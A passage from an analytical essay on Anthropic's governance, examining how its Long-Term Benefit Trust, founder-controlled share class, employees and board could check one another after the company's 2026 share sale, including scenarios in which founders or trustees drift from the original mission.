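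The thresholds give much less protection if the founders' own values have changed. Suppose the invented lab had adopted the stricter rules. Its founder has 60% of the votes, so the investors could not override the trust without her. But she owns all the founders' shares, so she can meet the first requirement alone. She then needs half of the Series A shares and three-quarters of the rest, and their owners want her to release the next model. The thresholds therefore protect the trust mainly when founders and investors disagree, although it is most likely to have to resist them when they agree.

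Anthropic is better placed than the invented lab because it has seven co-founders. If they owned equal numbers of voting shares, any four could have given the founders' consent before November 2025, but six would have had to agree afterwards. Two who still held to the original aims could then have blocked that consent, and the others would have needed 85% of all the votes instead.

The 2024 charter also required 75% of the board to approve such an amendment, which means four directors on a board of five. Once the trust had filled its three seats, its directors could block an amendment even if one of them voted for it.

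It is less clear whether stockholders could ever have used the charter alone to remove the trust's power. AI Lab Watch noticed that one article of the charter seemed to allow it with the votes above, while another seemed to forbid Anthropic from weakening the trust while the Class T shares existed. Anthropic amended the charter again in September 2026. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the blogger loops (2026) found nothing in the new version that lets other stockholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one requires the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes. loops concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement. That would make sense, because whoever can rewrite the agreement could presumably order the trustees to consent.

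Neither writer claimed to be a corporate lawyer, and Stein-Perlman warned that he would probably miss a well-hidden loophole. Still, two careful readers could not tell from the charter how the trust might end.

### A majority that lasted a month

Anthropic's trust would gain the right to elect a majority of directors on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised money so quickly that the date moved up to November 2024. Tying the trust's power to fundraising was a sensible choice for a founder worried about drift, because each investment that puts more pressure on her also brings her overseers closer to full power. But the trust took much longer to use its rights than to acquire them.

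| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | The trust was due to elect its first director |
| May 2024 | Anthropic announced that the trust had elected Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent |
| July 2024 | The trust could elect two of five directors |
| November 2024 | The trust could elect three of five |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joined |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former White House official and finance executive, joined |
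| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigned |

By the time Narasimhan joined, the board had seven seats and the trust could fill four of them. Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority. They had reached that majority 17 months after the trust gained the right to choose one.

After Kreps left the following month, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other stockholders: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and Yasmin Razavi, who represents investors. According to loops, the charter gives the chief executive an extra vote to break a tie, unless he has a conflict of interest. So if the board had split along those lines over a dangerous model, Dario Amodei would have decided. He would presumably have had no extra vote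 on his own dismissal, but a tied motion to dismiss him would normally have failed anyway. On 7 October 2026, weeks before the company's shares went on sale, the trust had still not replaced Kreps.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, describes the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board. The word is accurate because it includes both filled and vacant seats, but the board decides by the votes of the directors present.

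Under earlier versions of the charter, even a full set of the trust's directors could not have passed certain decisions by themselves. These decisions, listed in an unpublished agreement, could require the approval of either the investors' director or 61% of the board, and the trust's directors would have held only three of five seats (60%) or four of seven (57%). The September 2026 charter no longer contains the rule, though loops thought the investors' agreement probably still gave their director some powers.

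Only the trust could fill its board seats, so the founders are not obviously to blame for the delays. The trustees may have struggled to find qualified people without conflicts of interest, and the trust was itself short of trustees. Still, an overseer loses power by leaving its seats empty just as surely as by having them taken away. Events at OpenAI in 2023 had shown how much a few board vacancies can matter.

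All four directors chosen by the trust came from senior positions in business, and none had made a career in AI safety. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry, experience relevant to deciding whether a product is safe to release. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, he and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Directors like these know how to question a management team, but it is harder to predict whether they would vote to give up much of the company's revenue over a danger its own executives considered acceptable.

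### The trustees

Only one of the five original trustees, the chair Neil Buddy Shah, is still there.

| Trustee | Background | Time on the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Global health charity | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the research organisation RAND | 2023 to December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety research | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Global development charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
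| Zach Robinson | Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security policy | Since June 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics; former head of the US central bank | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysics | Since October 2026 |

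Going by these dates, the trust has not had all five trustees since December 2023, and it had three for more than a year after Christiano left. During that time, two trustees would have formed a majority and could have chosen most of Anthropic's board.

The trustees' backgrounds have also changed. At the start, one trustee, Paul Christiano, was a leading researcher on AI safety, and most of the others came from charities. Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. After Stubbs joined, the four trustees came from global health, national security, economics and physics. Anthropic's filing before the share sale still listed AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees are supposed to have, but none of the four had built a career in it.

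Anthropic (2026) defended the wider mix when it announced Cuéllar's appointment, saying that advanced AI would have significant effects on global health, international security and society. Shah added that the trust needed people who understood competition between nations. Trustees like Bernanke could also guard against drift, because five trustees from the small field of AI safety might all drift together, and Bernanke's reputation doesn't depend on what anyone in that field thinks of him. Stubbs, who has advised the US government on defence and technology, is used to examining technical evidence outside his own subject.

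The trustees can leave the evaluation of models to the directors if they choose good ones, but it is difficult to judge whether a director is asking the right questions about a safety test without understanding the test. Anthropic's safety policy also gives the trustees some technical work, such as approving the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. One specialist among the five would help considerably, and the trust had a seat free in October 2026.

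Critics also question whether the trustees are independent of the founders. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Both effects are plausible, and which matters more depends on whether the founders' values have drifted. In 2023 they had good reason to pick people who shared their fears about AI. If they later lost those fears, they would still have a right to be consulted about every new trustee.

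Cuéllar's departure is a more concrete reason for concern. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board*, reports that Cuéllar left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He had been a trustee for about seven months. Nothing public suggests that he was lenient with the company to get the job. But the rule against a financial stake is meant to keep trustees from profiting when Anthropic does well, and a senior position there would normally bring a salary and shares. A trustee who hopes for such an offer has a reason not to annoy the people who could make it. Barring former trustees from working for Anthropic for several years would remove most of the temptation, though it might also discourage some good candidates.

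### What else the trustees can do

The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources that are reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse a request to protect customers' confidential information, for example, or because the request would clearly cost far more than it was worth to the trust. The right to resources could matter more than the right to information, because part-time trustees who don't know AI safety could use it to get help from people who do, if Anthropic agreed the request was reasonable.

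The trustees advise the board and senior executives on AI's benefits and risks, in addition to their role under the safety policy. The first annual *Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026) ends with their commentary, so they have at least one regular opportunity to tell the public if they are unhappy.

Finally, Anthropic must warn the trust before certain major steps. The 2024 charter required five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of shares carrying at least half of the votes. According to loops, the 2026 version also covers the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. In five days the trustees would have to understand the deal, decide whether to oppose it, and persuade or replace their directors. Trustees who already worked closely with those directors might manage this, but a trust with vacancies would probably struggle.

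Under the published parts of Anthropic's charter, the trust can refuse to give up its Class T share, but on most other matters it gets advance notice and has to act through the board. The share carries no vote on questions that go to stockholders generally. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions, which is a broader claim than these provisions support.

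The trust is not publicly known to have dismissed a director, opposed a release or refused something that Anthropic's executives wanted. The closest it came to a test was in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause work on dangerous models. The trust was in a weak position to resist because it had three trustees and its directors did not yet have a majority on the board. No objection from a trustee has become public.

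The trustees may have agreed with the change, as some outside analysts did, or improved it in private, much as the Ben & Jerry's board settled its early disputes. But nobody has given evidence about the LTBT comparable to Zico Kolter's testimony that his committee at OpenAI had asked for delays. Stein-Perlman complained in 2024 that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The charter has since weakened his argument that stockholders could easily overrule the trust, but he was right that Anthropic had offered no example.

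His other demand was that Anthropic publish the trust agreement. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists "the trust and founder agreements" among the 33 exhibits that the company filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026. Trading in its shares began 24 days later. Anthropic had good reasons to keep the trust flexible while it was new, but those reasons don't explain why it kept the terms private. The agreement became available when Anthropic wanted to sell shares to the public, three years after it had asked the public to trust the arrangement.

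## Who can overrule whom at Anthropic after its share sale

The public could buy Anthropic's shares for the first time on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each. The buyers gained very little power over the company, because its new charter gives seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* had reported that the company was asking its existing shareholders to approve this arrangement. However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust kept its right to elect most of the directors.

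### Five classes of shares

| Class | Holder | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mostly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors, with conditions on one seat | None |
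| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | None |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports, based on the final prospectus, that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%. Neither company can use those shares to vote in board elections. If they sell to an unconnected buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and gain a vote, but all Class A shares together have only 49.9% of the vote.

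The co-founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Mark Zuckerberg faced losing his majority at Facebook when he made a similar promise. Anthropic's founders don't have this problem, because Class F has 50.1% of the general vote no matter how many shares the company issues or the founders give away. Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote.

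A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that if they can't reach a majority, its votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 70% of Class A votes favour a proposal, so does 70% of Class F's 50.1% of the total vote. Class A then contributes 34.9 percentage points and Class F 35.1, for a total of 70%. A deadlock among the founders therefore leaves the decision to the ordinary shareholders. The seven founders can tie on a yes-or-no question only if someone abstains or leaves.

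The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The seven are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Dina (2026) notes in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, whom the company has called a co-founder, has no part in deciding how to vote the share.

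### Three seats, three seats and one more

The general vote fills three of the board's seven seats, so the founders can choose those directors whenever four founders agree. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, were due to take two of the three seats. The third director had not been named as of late September.

The trust fills the other four board seats, but one of them, the "designated" director's, needs additional approval, as Zinner and Sharma (2026) point out in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. The trust's decision to appoint this director, or to remove them without cause, can go to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The trust chooses its other three directors freely.

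Four votes make a majority of the seven directors, so neither the founders' three directors nor the trust's other three can outvote the other group without the designated director's support.

Under Delaware's default rules, the founders can use Class F to block a charter amendment, but they need a majority of the board to propose one. An amendment that damages the trust's rights also needs the trust's consent. Anthropic may have stricter requirements for some changes. Stokel-Walker describes the structure as very hard to change without substantial agreement among several parties.

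### If the chief executive drifts alone

Suppose Dario Amodei decides to release a model that Anthropic's safety staff consider dangerous, and the other six founders disagree. The trust's four directors could dismiss him as chief executive on their own. If one of them were unwilling, Amodei's sister or the third general director could cast the fourth vote.

Amodei would have few ways to retaliate. He has only one vote in seven on how to use Class F, whereas the founder of the invented lab could sack her entire board with her 60% of the votes. Any four of the other founders could also use Class F to remove him from the board. The filing's exhibits show that he also votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo, but those votes can't defeat a united Class F. He couldn't rewrite the charter either unless most of the directors and most of the founders agreed.

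Anthropic's overseers are in a much stronger position than those at Meta, where Zuckerberg's votes decide every election, but their power still depends on the directors finding out about a dispute in time. Sharma explains that, under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust have to approve the Risk Report only in special circumstances, so in other cases the directors might not hear about a dispute until after the release.

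A board vacancy could also keep the chief executive in office. One of the trust's board seats was empty in early October. If the three remaining trust directors voted to dismiss him and all three general directors backed him, the motion would tie and fail. Even a valid dismissal might not last. In 2023, OpenAI's staff reversed their chief executive's dismissal within five days by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees have no formal vote on who runs the company, but they could make the same threat.

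### If most of the founders drift

Four founders whose values had drifted could outvote the other three, control Class F, and replace all three general directors with people who agreed with them.

Needing four people makes this less likely than drift by a single founder. If each of the seven had a 20% chance of drifting, independently of the rest, the chance that at least four would drift is about 3.3%. But these seven left OpenAI at around the same time, face the same competitors and include two siblings. If something moves all seven together in a quarter of cases, as in the earlier example with three overseeing bodies, the chance that a majority drifts is

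0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.033 = 0.075,

or 7.5%, more than twice as high.

The trust could respond by choosing three directors determined to resist. The result would then depend on the seventh.

| The designated director | Vote on the board | Can the trust's side dismiss the chief executive? | Can the founders' side propose a charter change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the trust | 4–3 for the trust | Yes | No |
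| Has left the seat empty | 3–3 | No | Only if the chief executive can break the tie |
| Sides with the founders | 4–3 for the founders | No | Yes |

The middle row is uncertain because we don't know whether the new charter lets the chief executive break ties, as loops found the charter in force before the sale did. If it does, the founders would gain from an empty seat, and employees could help them by rejecting the trust's nominees. If it doesn't, an even split would leave the chief executive in place but stop the board from approving anything new.

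Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust. The last row of the table shows the most plausible way to do so. If the designated director had adopted the founders' view, the trust would want a replacement, and the employees could block one.

Even with four directors and Class F, the founders couldn't abolish the trust's right to elect directors without the trust's approval. But they might not need to, because a 4–3 board majority could approve a dangerous model, keep the chief executive and weaken the safety policy, over which the trust has no veto. The trust would still elect directors, but the majority could outvote them on every important decision.

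It is hard to predict how the employees would vote. Many own shares that a cautious board might make less valuable, and the founders run the company, so over several years they influence who is hired and can vote. But Google's staff opposed a military contract despite owning stock. A formal vote may also produce a better answer than the letter at OpenAI did, because an Anthropic employee could vote for the trust's director without giving up a job or guessing what everyone else would do, especially in a secret ballot.

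The rules for calling the vote matter too. If the founders can call one whenever the trust tries to change the designated director, they can force the trustees to campaign among people who work for the founders. Requiring a large majority of employees to block the trust would make that less dangerous. Letting the trustees explain their reasons to the staff without the executives' permission would also help.

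### If the trustees drift

The trustees could drift by becoming reluctant to upset a company that might later employ them, or by adopting such a strict idea of safety that they oppose almost every release. Because their terms last a year and a majority chooses new trustees, three determined trustees could replace the other two within a year. There is no limit on how often their own terms can be renewed.

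The founders have no vote on these appointments, but the trustees must notify the board's nominating committee in advance. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, sits on that committee. She could object, but the trustees could go ahead anyway.

Suppose the trustees became too strict and wanted to dismiss a chief executive with a good safety record. They could freely replace three directors but would need a fourth vote. If the designated director refused to provide it, the employees could stop the trustees from removing that director without cause. The employees' vote could therefore help loyal founders defeat trustees whose values had drifted, but it could also help founders who had drifted defeat the trust. In either case, both sides would claim to be defending the mission, and the employees would have to decide which to believe.

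If the designated director agreed with the trustees, their four directors could dismiss the chief executive. They still could not change the charter without the founders, who could use their Class F shares to vote down any proposal. The founders might then accept the dismissal, challenge it in court or encourage the staff to resist.

Drift towards leniency would be harder to notice, because the trust's directors would just ask fewer questions and approve what the executives proposed. Founders who still held to the original aims would have three directors and could try to persuade a fourth. They could also sue. Sharma reports that the holder of Class F has its own right to enforce the trust agreement, as do the company and the voting trustees. If the founders and most of the trustees had drifted together, a single dissenting trustee might be the only insider willing to go to court.

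Outside shareholders face a much higher barrier to enforcing the trust. They must have held at least 10% of the voting shares, excluding Class F and any shares the trustees own, for a year, and must keep that stake until the lawsuit ends. Shares bought in the November sale can't count toward the threshold until November 2027. Two days after the shares were priced, a tenth of Class A was worth roughly $100 billion. Suing over how the directors balance profit and mission takes only $2 million worth of shares. Sharma stresses that the 10% rule covers only enforcement of the trust, so shareholders can still bring other claims against the company or its directors.

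The trust's original design also included a safeguard against drifting trustees, the stockholder override that Morley and colleagues described in 2023. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could still end the trust. The original voting tests must have changed, because one required separate approval from holders of Series A and other preferred shares, and none of the five current share classes is preferred stock.

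Any new test would work very differently if it counted all general votes, because the founders now have just over half of them. If it required 85%, as one of the old tests did, the investors could never meet it without Class F. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points from Class A's 49.9, or about 70% of the Class A votes, and their own Class A shares would supply some of these. With a 75% test, they would need about half of the Class A votes. Such a supermajority rule would protect the trust against investors acting alone, but would protect it less if the founders and investors both wanted to abandon an expensive safety promise.

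### If the founders leave

The founders' control could become more concentrated before it ended. Class F survives even if only three founders remain, and two of them would then form a majority. If the last three included both Amodeis, the siblings could decide how to cast 50.1% of the vote. If each founder has an independent 20% chance of drifting, as assumed earlier, the chance that a majority has drifted rises from 3.3% with seven founders to 10.4% with three.

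Dina reports that the founders can also name ranked successors and keep the names confidential. Naming successors could prevent a sudden death from upsetting the balance of power, but if the names are confidential, outsiders can't assess the people who might inherit a founder's role. If successors counted as founders, Class F could outlast all seven. Lichtenberg describes the share as ending when fewer than three of the original seven remain, which suggests that successors don't count for that purpose.

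Once Class F ended, the ordinary shareholders would elect the three general directors. KSL reports that the board would then divide into three groups of similar size, with members serving staggered three-year terms. Someone who bought most of the Class A shares would need several elections to win all three general seats, and the trust's four directors would still outnumber those three.

The trust would then be by far the strongest body at Anthropic. Its four directors could dismiss the chief executive and block any charter amendment by refusing to propose it, though shareholders could reject the amendments the directors did propose. Whether the employees still had a say over the designated director would matter a great deal, since the trust would no longer face a united group of founders.

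It would also matter whether the trust could still remove its directors freely. Under Delaware's default rules, shareholders can remove directors who serve staggered terms only for cause. If Anthropic's charter applied that rule to the trust's directors, the trustees might have to wait as long as three years to replace one whose values had drifted. An explicit right to remove them at any time would avoid that delay.

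Mowshowitz agrees that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have gone, but thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The current trustees' backgrounds partly support this view. While the founders remain, trustees can rely on people who have worked on AI safety for years. Later trustees would have to judge the company's models without them, so the trust's right to ask for staff and advice would matter more.

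Anthropic has also planned for the possible end of Class T. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. That safeguard is limited because the law leaves directors so much freedom. Without the trust, shareholders who cared mostly about profit could choose those directors.

### Whether investors should have more say

Anthropic presents the structure as a way to balance its goals as a public benefit corporation. The argument for it is that no single group can take complete control. The founders can't replace the trustees, the trustees can't choose the general directors, and the employees may decide a dispute between them. The Jerusalem Post contrasts this with SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds most of the power.

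These checks are more effective if each group makes its own judgments. The founders helped choose the first trustees, their representatives hear about new trustees in advance, and the employees work for the founders. These ties make the groups more likely to drift in the same direction, though they don't make the other groups obey the founders. So far, the founders and the trust have had no public dispute that would show how independent they are.

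Investors have the clearest reason to complain. Anthropic warned in its October filing that people who buy Class A shares will usually be unable "to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. Popular AI argues that this could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns but also leaves important decisions to a small group. The investors bought the shares knowing this, and many probably trust the present founders, but they would have very little recourse if those founders changed.

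Giving ordinary shareholders more votes would not necessarily make Anthropic safer. At Meta, outside shareholders strongly supported equal voting rights, but few backed the proposals on child safety and oversight of data for AI. An investor who lost faith in Anthropic's founders might want faster releases, better cost control or a different chief executive rather than a stricter safety policy.

Some investors have influence that doesn't depend on votes. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft all sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, and all bought Class N shares alongside the public sale. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If the directors delayed a profitable model, Anthropic might miss such a target and lose expected funding. Zinner notes that suppliers also have contractual rights over financing and unpaid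 rent, though there is no evidence that any of them has used these rights to pressure the company.

Sharma suggests that boards test their promises by working out what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic has about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year after September 2026, or about $17 billion for every 90 days. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the November share sales. Those proceeds alone would cover the commitments for six such periods, although Anthropic would also have to pay salaries and other costs.

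That gives the directors more freedom to stop a dangerous model than OpenAI's board had in 2023. It also makes founders whose values have drifted less vulnerable to investors, who forced out Travis Kalanick and Adam Neumann when their companies needed support. But Anthropic's commitments total roughly $900 billion over a longer period, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. As these come due, the company will need far more revenue or new funding, and its suppliers and investors may gain influence over both the founders and the trust.
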